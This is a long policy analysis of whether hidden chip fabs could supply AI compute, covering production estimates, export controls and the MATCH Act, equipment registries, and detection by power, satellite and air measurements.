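Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. According to a footnote, the figure is half that for models without *sparsity*, a pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work. The TPU could not skip work this way, so the fair figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion, or 21.5 times the TPU's.

The TPU, made at 28 nm, measures at most 331 square millimeters, so it performs about 280 billion operations a second per square millimeter. Doubling the width of every feature leaves room for a quarter as many circuits and roughly halves the clock speed, so the same area performs about an eighth as many operations a second. By this simple rule, the figure would be about 2.8 billion at 130 nm and 6 million at 1 µm.

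The rule roughly matches the performance of real chips. At 1 µm it predicts a clock speed of 20 megahertz, and Intel's 486, first made at that scale, started at 25 megahertz. At 10 µm it predicts 73,000 operations a second for a chip of 12 square millimeters. Intel's 4004, which had that size and process, executed up to about 92,000 instructions a second, though each did much less than an 8-bit multiplication.

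The other assumptions are:

- The garage finishes one 50 mm wafer a week, with chips the size of a 4004. Its yield is between practically zero and 10%. The higher figure would require a fault rate of one in 1,000 transistors, against roughly one in 40 for Zeloof's Z2.
- The cleanroom finishes one 100 mm wafer a week, with chips of 10 square millimeters. Its defect density is between Fudan's and Motorola's in 1974.
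- The plant with secondhand 130 nm tools processes 500 to 2,000 wafers of 200 mm a month. (All of Russia's fabs together process about 8,000.) Its chips measure 100 square millimeters, and it has 0.5 to 2 defects per square centimeter.
- The state-backed 28 nm plant processes 1,000 to 10,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. It makes chips like the TPU, with 0.1 to 0.5 defects per square centimeter.

| Maker | Wafers a year | Chips per wafer | Yield | Operations a second per chip | A year's chips, in H100s |
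|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage, 10 µm | 50 | 130 | 0–10% | 73,000 | at most 1/40,000,000 |
| Cleanroom, 1 µm | 50 | 600 | 2–57% | 61 million | 1/54,000 to 1/1,900 |
| Secondhand plant, 130 nm | 6,000–24,000 | 270 | 14–61% | 280 billion | 30 to 550 |
| State-backed plant, 28 nm | 12,000–120,000 | 175 | 19–72% | 92 trillion | 18,000 to 700,000 |

For example, the lower figure for the state-backed plant is

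12,000 × 175 × 0.19 × 92 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10^19 operations a second

which is about 18,500 times the H100's 1,979 trillion.

The ranges are wide but do not overlap, so better yield data would not change the ranking. The biggest difference is between the cleanroom and the secondhand plant. The plant's smaller features give it about 450 times as much arithmetic per square millimeter, and it processes hundreds of times as many wafers, each with four times the area.

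A plant also needs a chip design. Google took 15 months to go from starting the TPU project to running the chip in its data centers, and the paper describing the chip lists more than 70 authors. A state does not have to stop at 28 nm, since SMIC already makes far more advanced accelerators in large numbers.

### The smallest useful processor

For a controller, the main question is whether a maker can get enough transistors to work on one chip. The table compares three real processors. The last column gives the highest fault rate at which 1% of the chips would still work, if faults are independent. At that yield, the garage would make about 65 working 4004s a year.

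| Processor | Year | Transistors | Process | Area | Fault rate for a 1% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 (4-bit) | 1971 | 2,300 | 10 µm | 12 mm² | 1 in 500 |
| MOS 6502 (8-bit) | 1975 | 4,500 | about 9 µm | 20 mm² | 1 in 1,000 |
| ARM1 (32-bit) | 1985 | 25,000 | 3 µm | 50 mm² | 1 in 5,400 |

The ARM1 was the first processor in the family that now runs most phones and many microcontrollers. With one faulty transistor in 1,250, Fudan's team could make a 4004 or a 6502 at this yield, but not an ARM1.

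A yield of 1% would ruin a business, but it can be enough for someone who needs a few dozen controllers and has a machine to pick out the working chips.

Which processor is good enough depends on the machine. A 4004 can read a sensor and adjust a valve many times a second. Balancing a drone takes nine multiplications per correction, three for each axis. A 6502 has no multiplication circuit, so each one takes roughly 500 clock cycles in software. At 1 megahertz, that allows

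1,000,000 / (9 × 500) ≈ 220 corrections a second

before it has read a sensor or set a motor, which is barely adequate. The ARM1 ran at 6 megahertz and handled 32 bits at a time, so it could do the job comfortably.

A chip's area limits how coarse the process can be, because yield falls as area grows. At Motorola's 1974 defect density of 5.5 per square centimeter, yield falls to 1% when a chip reaches about 84 square millimeters. A 4004 would be that large if every feature were √(84/12) ≈ 2.6 times as wide, as in a process of about 26 µm. The enlarged chip would still execute around 35,000 instructions a second. For the ARM1, the same calculation gives a limit of about 4 µm. These limits are approximate, since wider features tolerate larger specks of dust.

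Hacker Fab already makes transistors with 5 µm gates, which are small enough for a valve controller, but amateurs need a lower fault rate to make the controller. All three processors also need a separate memory chip to hold their program. Ordinary memory chips contain no processor, so a rule about processors would not stop anyone from buying them.

The 130 nm plant does not have this difficulty. If it made only 10-square-millimeter controllers, it would produce 14 to 66 million a year.

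### Why memory and links matter more than arithmetic

The first TPU is much further behind the H100 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. It reads 34 gigabytes a second from its main memory, according to Jouppi and colleagues, and the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, about 99 times as much.

A chip that runs a language model for one user reads each 8-bit weight, which takes up one byte, once per token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The TPU can therefore do only

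34 billion bytes × 2 = 68 billion operations a second

which is less than a thousandth of its 92 trillion. It could use the rest only by applying each weight to about 1,350 requests at once. An H100 needs about 300. Each request also takes up memory for the text so far, so a TPU with 8 gigabytes would run out of space long before it reached 1,350.

Google saw this problem with much smaller models. It tested six programs that represented 95% of the work its data centers did running neural networks, and memory speed limited four of them. In a simulation, quadrupling the memory speed tripled average performance, but quadrupling the clock speed barely helped. The largest of those programs had 100 million weights, while Kimi K3 has 28,000 times as many.

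Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, trace the imbalance to a long trend. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory speed rose only 17-fold. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by keeping the whole model in memory on the processor chip. Models soon outgrew this on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory.

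Large models also have to be split across many chips. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1,500 gigabytes, which takes at least 19 H100s or about 175 TPUs. If the chips share the work of each layer, they have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. The messages are small, so Ma and Patterson find that the delay before a message arrives matters more than how much data the link can carry. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer needs two exchanges, and each exchange takes 50 microseconds. The exchanges alone take

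60 × 2 × 50 microseconds = 6 milliseconds per token

so the model cannot write more than about 170 tokens a second for one user, no matter how many chips the owner adds. H100s exchange data with each other at up to 900 gigabytes a second. The first TPU had no direct link to other TPUs and communicated through its host computer.

A 28 nm maker could fix much of the memory problem, though not the delays. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that GDDR5, the graphics memory in Nvidia's K80 GPU, would have given the TPU more than five times the memory speed. The change would have enlarged the chip by about 10%, but Google could have saved the same area elsewhere. At around 180 gigabytes a second each, 19 of these chips would match an H100's memory speed, close to the 21.5 needed to match its arithmetic.

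The maker would still have to buy the memory, because a plant that makes processors cannot normally make memory chips too. Only three companies make the stacked memory used in an H100. Ordinary memory is widely sold but much slower. A current DDR5 module transfers 51 gigabytes a second, so matching the memory bandwidth of one H100 would take 66 modules.

### What it takes to match 1,000 H100s

When running a model, matching the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s takes 21,500 TPUs, and matching their memory speed takes about 98,500. The redesigned TPU with graphics memory would reduce the total to about 21,500.

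Training is harder because it normally uses floating-point numbers, which the TPU cannot handle. The best real comparison is the K80, also a 28 nm chip, which researchers commonly used for training in 2015. Each of its two dies does 2.8 trillion operations a second, while an H100 does about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity. Matching one H100's operations per second would take about 353 K80 dies.

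A chip designed for training would do better. Jouppi and colleagues note that a 16-bit floating-point multiplication can take six times the area and energy of an 8-bit integer one. A chip the size of the TPU might then reach 92 / 6 ≈ 15 trillion operations a second, at which rate 65 chips would match one H100. This is an upper limit, because the gap between floating-point and integer operations is even wider for addition.

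The table assumes 1,000 wafers a month and the same defect densities as before.

| Task | 28 nm chip | Chips | Power of the chips | Wafers | Production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, by arithmetic | First TPU | 21,500 | 1.6 MW | 170–650 | 5–20 days |
| Running, by memory speed | First TPU | 98,500 | 7.4 MW | 780–3,000 | 3–13 weeks |
| Training | Custom 16-bit chip | 65,000 | 5 MW | 520–2,000 | 2–9 weeks |
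| Training | K80 die | 353,000 | 53 MW | 6,300–60,000 | 6 months–5 years |

A thousand H100s draw up to 0.7 megawatts, not counting the rest of each server. At its rated power, a TPU server uses about 215 watts per TPU, nearly three times the chip's own 75. At that rate, 98,500 TPUs would need about 21 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center but a lot for a building disguised as a warehouse.

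So a state that controls a small 28 nm plant could run models at a useful scale within months. Training a frontier model is a much larger job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations. Finishing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At 28 nm, the same job would take 1.9 million custom chips or 10 million K80 dies.

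At 10,000 wafers a month, the custom chips would take about six weeks to six months to make, and the K80 dies at least a year and a half. The chips would draw between 140 megawatts and 1.5 gigawatts, not counting the servers. These figures are optimistic because training chips have to combine their results after every batch of data, and millions of slow chips would spend much more of their time waiting for each other than 29,000 fast ones would.

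Training a frontier model on 130 nm chips is not feasible. Matching one H100 would take about 7,100 of them, which together would draw around 160 kilowatts if they used as much power per square millimeter as the TPU.

### How the answer changes as AI needs less computing

The price of using AI is falling fast, but a hidden chipmaker benefits from only part of that fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months. The price falls about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

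Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition, which don't reduce the number of operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They looked at open-weight models, which many companies sell access to at thin margins. After removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they found that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability fell roughly threefold each year. That figure is the relevant one for someone who makes chips instead of buying them, but it is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

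For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about ten, but its individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

The next table applies these rates to the 28 nm chips needed to match 1,000 H100s today. Price has a separate column because it does not determine how many chips a maker needs.

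| Years from now | Price of running (13× a year) | TPUs for running, by arithmetic (3× a year) | K80 dies for training (10× a year) | Training range (50× to 2× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21,500 | 353,000 | – |
| 1 | 1/13 | 7,200 | 35,000 | 7,100–177,000 |
| 2 | 1/170 | 2,400 | 3,500 | 140–88,000 |
| 3 | 1/2,200 | 800 | 350 | 3–44,000 |

At the central rates, the chips for either task would fit on about seven good wafers after three years. The last row is unreliable because the price column does not account for the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, and because three K80 dies could not hold a large model.

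Small makers might also gain less than the averages suggest if many improvements save more computing in larger training runs. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and 26 in a run 30 times as large. Another shortcut, *distillation*, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. It can save a great deal of computing, but somebody must have trained the larger model first.

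The table also uses a fixed level of ability, while the leading companies keep advancing. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). A 28 nm chipmaker could therefore reach today's level in a few years and still be far behind the frontier.

Running somebody else's model is easier than training one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but Barnett points out that a few GPUs can run the finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. A top consumer card reads about a terabyte a second from memory. Thirty first-generation TPUs, or six fitted with graphics memory, would match that speed, and one good 28 nm wafer holds about 125 working TPUs.

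Even 130 nm chips might be enough to run a fairly capable model for one person. Graphics cards of that era read roughly 20 to 30 gigabytes a second from memory, so 35 to 50 chips like theirs would match a modern card's memory speed. Each chip would need to do about 50 billion operations a second to keep up with its memory when serving one user, and by the scaling rule it could do 280 billion. In theory, one or two wafers from a secondhand plant would provide enough chips, and the machine would also need ordinary memory chips and about a kilowatt of power. Nobody appears to have built such a machine, and delays in passing data between the chips could make it much slower.

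Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today but could become feasible as dangerous models need less computing. They expect hidden clusters of existing chips to become the bigger problem first, because a cluster is smaller than the fab that would supply it. The estimates here support that order for the next few years, since a few dozen smuggled GPUs provide as much computing as more than a thousand 28 nm chips, and the buyer does not have to build a fab.

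## Can chipmaking equipment and supplies be tracked?

Governments could track most of the machines that make advanced chips, because only a few companies build them and those companies have to keep repairing them. The tools for making simple controllers are harder to track, because many thousands are already in private hands, brokers resell them, and an owner can often keep one running without the manufacturer.

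### What a fab has to buy

A fab buys its machines once but keeps buying wafers, chemicals, gases and spare parts for as long as it runs. The table lists the main suppliers and compares how hard each item is to replace at the two ends of the industry.

| Item | Leading suppliers | For advanced chips | For a simple controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | One maker of EUV, two of immersion | Common secondhand |
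| Etching machines | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Few makers, including some in China | Many makers |
| Deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Few makers, including some in China | Many makers |
| Ion implanters | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Few makers | Secondhand, or a furnace instead |
| Inspection tools | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi | Few makers | An ordinary microscope |
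| Photomasks | Chipmakers' own shops, Photronics, Dai Nippon Printing | Few makers | Many shops, or no mask at all |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Five main makers | Ordinary goods |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Few makers, mostly Japanese | Many makers |
| Special gases | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products | Few makers at the highest purity | Industrial goods, some of them toxic |
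| Parts and servicing | The toolmakers, Zeiss, Cymer, Gigaphoton | Few makers | Brokers and machine shops |

Advanced chips therefore depend on a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls an input a *chokepoint* if advanced chipmaking requires it and only the United States and its allies produce it. The paper recommends that these countries normally refuse to license exports to China of EUV and immersion machines, advanced photomasks and photoresists, and the software a fab needs. China would then have to keep importing its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could allow most commercial sales while blocking those for weapons or surveillance.

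The same argument applies to a safety check. A country that has to import its accelerators gets whatever the exporters build into them.

A chokepoint lasts only until someone else learns to make the product. Khan expected China to remain dependent on foreign tools, partly because only 8% of its early chip subsidies went to equipment and materials, but Chinese toolmakers have since won much of their home market for etching and deposition equipment. Lithography machines and photoresist are still strong chokepoints because Chinese firms supply far less of both. Nothing in the table is a chokepoint for a controller made at 1 µm.

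### The rules in late 2026

The United States requires licenses to export advanced chipmaking tools to China and tightly restricts sales to companies on its Entity List. The Netherlands, which already blocked EUV machines, has required licenses for ASML's newer immersion machines since 2023 and for two older models since 2024. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in 2023.

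These rules differ most on servicing. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The two companies can even service models their governments no longer let them sell there.

Washington substantively updated its chip controls in November 2026. ChinaTalk had written in mid-2026 that there had been no such update since December 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also makes it harder for a foundry to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

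The US government introduced another rule in September 2025, extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule would not cover a partner company with no shared ownership on paper, which matters for networks like the Huawei-linked fabs.

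The largest pending change is the MATCH Act, which would push allies to adopt American rules on sales and servicing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026. The text the committee considered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would have federal agencies draw up a yearly list of chokepoint equipment and of the fabs that make advanced chips in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agencies would consider whole machines and also parts, including ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

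Allies would have 240 days to match the American controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. The bill as introduced gave them 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. After that, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or chips presumably made with American technology. The second criterion probably covers every modern tool. The House text requires a license for servicing, which officials would normally refuse, although press reports describe a ban. The House text expires after five years, although ChinaTalk suggests the act would make the controls almost permanent.

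The Dutch government strongly objects to the US bill. Its trade minister told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense bill in December, but it may have to wait until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

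Allied resistance has defeated such a rule before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order within months. In ChinaTalk's view, the MATCH Act would meet less resistance, because talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years and the bill threatens their companies' sales rather than their energy supply.

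### What happens to the record when a machine is resold

An applicant for a US export license names the buyer, the final user, the machine, its value and its intended use. The restrictions still apply after export, so a foreign owner may need new permission to sell the machine, though officials learn of the sale only if the owner applies or somebody reports it. Exporters have to keep their records for only five years, but ASML has said that over 90% of the lithography machines it has sold are still in use.

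Many sales create no license record, because domestic sales do not need an export license and many older tools can cross a border without one. Customs forms describe such goods by broad category and value. A registry would instead follow each machine by serial number from owner to owner until somebody scrapped it.

A large, well-known exporter can also break the rules for years. In February 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials over ion implanters worth about $126 million. In 2021 and 2022, the company sent the machines from the United States to its South Korean subsidiary, which shipped them on to SMIC without the required licenses. Although everyone involved kept ordinary business records, the case took more than three years to settle, and SMIC had received the machines long before then.

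The secondhand market is harder to watch. Sellers include chipmakers closing a line or moving to larger wafers. Brokers find buyers, and refurbishers replace worn parts and test the machines. Some original makers, including ASML, refurbish and sell their own old models. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the market's size, since most sales are private.

Buyers of used equipment are mostly ordinary manufacturers of power chips, sensors and controllers, along with universities and startups. Nearly everything for a 200 mm line comes up for sale, including the steppers, furnaces, etchers and implanters needed to make controllers. Both NM-Tech in Russia and Sam Zeloof in his garage relied on used machines. Few sales of leading-edge scanners could escape the manufacturer's notice, because each scanner weighs many tons, costs tens of millions of dollars even when used, and needs specialists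 to take it apart and reinstall it.

### What servicing and supplies reveal

Servicing shows where a machine is now and whether it is running, not just where it was delivered. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. The machines also generate data that even the fabs cannot see, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography. An equipment maker with this access could tell if a scanner had moved or was printing far more wafers than its owner declared.

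The light source shows why a modern scanner needs constant attention. An immersion machine's laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second. Suppose its main chamber lasts 30 billion pulses, a plausible figure for a modern laser, and the laser fires for half of each day (43,200 seconds). The chamber then lasts

30 billion / (6,000 × 43,200) ≈ 116 days

so the owner needs about three a year. Only a few companies make them, and a customer who keeps ordering them almost certainly has a working scanner.

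Experts disagree about how long such machines would run without their makers. Some told ChinaTalk that all of China's machines would fail within a year, but ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop so abruptly. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are local, and Chinese fabs could hire them by offering higher pay. Parts would be harder to get, though the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to replace some of the light sources, and unauthorized suppliers already sell parts based on leaked designs. A fab could also strip some machines to repair others. Output and precision would most likely decline gradually, which would hurt 7 nm production long before it affected older chips.

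There is also an argument that a ban on servicing would backfire. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has 350 immersion scanners worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to stop servicing them, Chinese toolmakers could take over, study every part and collect the machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs. This objection is serious, but it probably overstates how well service contracts protect ASML's technology. The team behind China's EUV prototype has already used components from older ASML machines, so owners can take machines apart even with the contracts in place. A more certain drawback of a ban is that ASML would lose track of the machines.

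Old machines, like many of those in Russia's fabs, need much less help. They use simpler parts that a good machine shop can often copy, and many old steppers run on mercury lamps instead of lasers. An owner can keep one running for decades with parts from scrapped machines.

Chemicals give away a large fab but not a small one. Coating a 300 mm wafer takes roughly 2 milliliters of photoresist per layer. A 28 nm plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month with 40 patterned layers each would use

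120,000 wafers × 40 layers × 2 ml = 9,600 liters a year

The university-scale team described earlier, making 50 small wafers a year with ten layers each, would use less than one liter. An ordinary research lab might use more. Makers of solar panels and displays also buy many of the gases, so a silane purchase alone is weak evidence of chipmaking.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examines how much of their system would carry over to AI chips.

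States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. Intelligence agencies watch trade in nuclear equipment for suspicious purchases. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal also required the country to get approval through a UN channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

Purchase records can expose a lie even when the goods are ordinary. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation. It told the IAEA that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. The contradiction between the two stated uses weakened Syria's explanation, though it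 did not prove what the building was.

Baker sketches a similar system for advanced AI chips, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Each state would give an international body the location and unique identifier of each of its chipmaking machines. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines at declared fabs and check what each fab bought. To find undeclared fabs, they would monitor suppliers' sales for purchases that no declared fab could account for. They would also use satellites, and could demand access to suspicious sites. The few most important suppliers might also have cameras and guards at their gates to check what leaves. Inspectors would watch the destruction of retired machines.

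Detailed declarations help even if some are false, because detail makes a false one easier to disprove. An inspector who finds a scanner in a warehouse learns little if the state has reported only a total of 400. If the state has reported each scanner's serial number and location, the inspector can check the scanner against the list, and a single mismatch shows that the report is false.

Purchase records alone would be too imprecise to verify a large fab's output. Suppose a declared 28 nm plant makes 10,000 wafers a month and inspectors can estimate its use of materials to within 5%. The plant could hide 500 wafers a month, or 6,000 a year. If each wafer held about 125 working chips like Google's first TPU, that would yield 750,000 chips, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 35,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to count wafers directly, and Baker suggests doing so with instruments on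 the machines or their power supplies.

The nuclear record supports monitoring but also shows the limits of relying on declarations. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Its weaker predecessor, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. A chip registry would likewise need outside information to find a fab whose owner had declared nothing.

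The supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which would give chip inspectors one advantage over nuclear inspectors. But uranium is radioactive, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, while a chip fab leaves no equally distinctive trace.

### How well a registry would work

A registry's value depends mostly on how many machines already lack a record and how soon their owners need the maker again.

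| | Leading-edge tools | Mature production tools | Laboratory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Immersion or EUV scanner | 365 nm stepper, ion implanter | Small furnace, mask aligner |
| Makers | One or two | Several, plus refurbishers | Dozens, or the users themselves |
| Needs the maker's parts | Within months | Sometimes not for years | Rarely |
| Existing machines | Makers know where most are | Many resold, with patchy records | Mostly untraceable |
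| Likely coverage | Nearly all, if the makers' governments cooperate | New sales and honest owners | Very little |

A registry of leading-edge scanners could start from the makers' sales and service records. ASML could report any machine that changed owners or moved, or whose owner stopped ordering parts. The main exception is China's new domestic scanners, which would appear only if China joined. A registry also cannot stop a state from openly using machines it already has.

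A registry of mature tools would help against a company or criminal network trying to equip a whole production line, since that would take dozens of registered machines. It would do little against a buyer who needs only a few machines and is willing to wait for unregistered ones. A registry of laboratory tools would mostly burden schools and researchers, who could build some of these tools themselves, as Hacker Fab did with its stepper.

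The paperwork itself would take fairly little labor. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that its standard license application takes 29.7 minutes to complete. If the world's fabs had 300,000 machines and each needed one such form a year, the forms would take about 150,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 75 full-time employees.

Physical checks would cost more, and how much that matters depends on the price of the tool. By @lithos_graphein's figures, an immersion scanner in China is worth about $71 million on average. A yearly inspection costing $10,000 would cost less than 0.02% of that, but half the price of a $20,000 laboratory furnace.

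Delays and lost sales are a larger burden than paperwork. A fab that waits weeks for permission to replace a broken laser loses far more money than the form costs. Fabs also regard their tool lists as trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to estimate capacity and guess at the process. A registry that only recorded sales would avoid most of the cost of a ban. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

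The registry would best start with EUV and immersion scanners and the electron-beam machines that write advanced masks. These machines are few, expensive and dependent on their makers, and an accelerator plant needs all of them or close substitutes. The registry could then cover new production steppers, with brokers simply required to report each resale. Extending it to every furnace and microscope would add a lot of work and still not find the tools that people already have.

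## Could a hidden fab be detected from its physical traces and its people?

A leading-edge fab is too big to hide from satellites and power companies, but a lab that makes a few hundred controllers uses no more power or water than many ordinary businesses. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a plant that makes millions of controllers in an ordinary-looking factory. Governments would most likely learn of such a plant from someone who knew about it, then check the tip with physical measurements.

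### How much power and water a fab uses

A fab's fans, chillers and pumps run day and night, even when few wafers are moving. Rough averages for the industry from around 2000 are 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 20 liters of water per square centimeter of wafer. The secondhand 130 nm plant described earlier processes up to 2,000 wafers of 200 mm a month, so it would use

2,000 × 314 cm² × 1.5 ≈ 940,000 kilowatt-hours a month

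or an average of 1.3 megawatts (MW). For a fab that processes 100,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, the same average gives 145 MW. Real sites do reach this size. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, lists chip fabs among about fifty US industrial sites that average 150 MW or more.

These averages don't apply to a university lab, because it has to keep its air clean however few wafers it makes. The Illinois cleanroom covers about 177 square meters. If its ceiling filters push air down at 0.45 meters a second, a typical speed for a class 100 room, the fans move 80 cubic meters a second and draw roughly 57 kilowatts. Cooling, exhaust and tools probably bring the total to between 100 and 300 kilowatts.

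The last column of the table interpolates from Parshall's counts of American sites. The staff figures are rough.

| Maker | Average power | Water a day | Staff | US sites that use as much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fab | 145 MW | 47 million liters | thousands | about 50 |
| State-backed 28 nm plant | 1.5–15 MW | 0.5–5 million liters | hundreds | 800–13,000 |
| Secondhand 130 nm plant | 0.3–1.3 MW | 100,000–410,000 liters | 100 or more | 16,000–90,000 |
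| University lab | 0.1–0.3 MW | up to a few thousand liters | about 15 | 90,000–300,000 |

A garage fab's power use is far below all of these. Hacker Fab's equipment draws 4.5 kilowatts, but making one device a week takes only about ten hours, so it would average 0.27 kilowatts over the week, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for a typical American household.

### Buildings, heat and waste

Construction gives the earliest warning of a new fab. TSMC's first Arizona plant took three years to go from groundbreaking to trial wafers, and satellites could see the work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to monitoring for new advanced fabs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say satellites can detect fab construction, but warn that images may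 not distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings. A small fab would be at least as hard to recognize as a data center, especially in a converted warehouse.

Nearly all the electricity a fab uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it can be visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten write that data centers above about 10 MW usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A fab also has other visible features, such as exhaust stacks and nitrogen tanks, so it might be recognizable in satellite images at a somewhat smaller size, but nobody appears to have run the same test on fabs.

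Baker mentions looking for roofs where snow does not settle as a cheap way to spot heated buildings. The owner can respond by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists both tricks for data centers. Intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction, but these may not show what it is for.

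The larger 130 nm plant would use about as much water as a big American hospital, so its water use would not attract attention. Its wastewater is more distinctive, because etching with hydrofluoric acid leaves fluoride in it and the usual developer, TMAH, has few large uses outside chips and displays. A sewage company could test for fluoride and TMAH, but the owner could treat the waste or truck it away, and a 1 µm process can use other developers.

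Toxic gases need special storage and, in many places, a permit from the fire department. A serious leak could also bring emergency services to the site. However, small deliveries are weak evidence of a hidden fab because research labs buy the same gases.

### Can air measurements find a single plant?

The best-known precedent involves CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used to make foam. Countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2010, but global emissions began to rise a few years later. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

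They used a method called inversion. A weather model runs backward from each measurement to find where the air had been, and a second calculation finds the pattern of emissions that best fits all the measurements. This located the source only to within a province or two. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified individual factories by talking to people in the foam business.

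Air data can also show that a country is keeping its promises. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) found evidence in 6,814 new measurements that the phase-out of a related gas had succeeded.

Fabs emit long-lived fluorinated gases, including carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) and nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). *ForgetMeNot* (2025) traces fluorinated emissions mainly to plasma etching, chamber cleaning, lithography and cooling, and notes that newer processes tend to emit more because they repeat these steps more often.

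Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, applied inversion to both, using measurements from the Gosan station in South Korea. Their results for 2015 show how precise the method is for whole countries:

| Country and gas | Emissions in 2015 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, NF3 | 600 tonnes | ± 70 tonnes |
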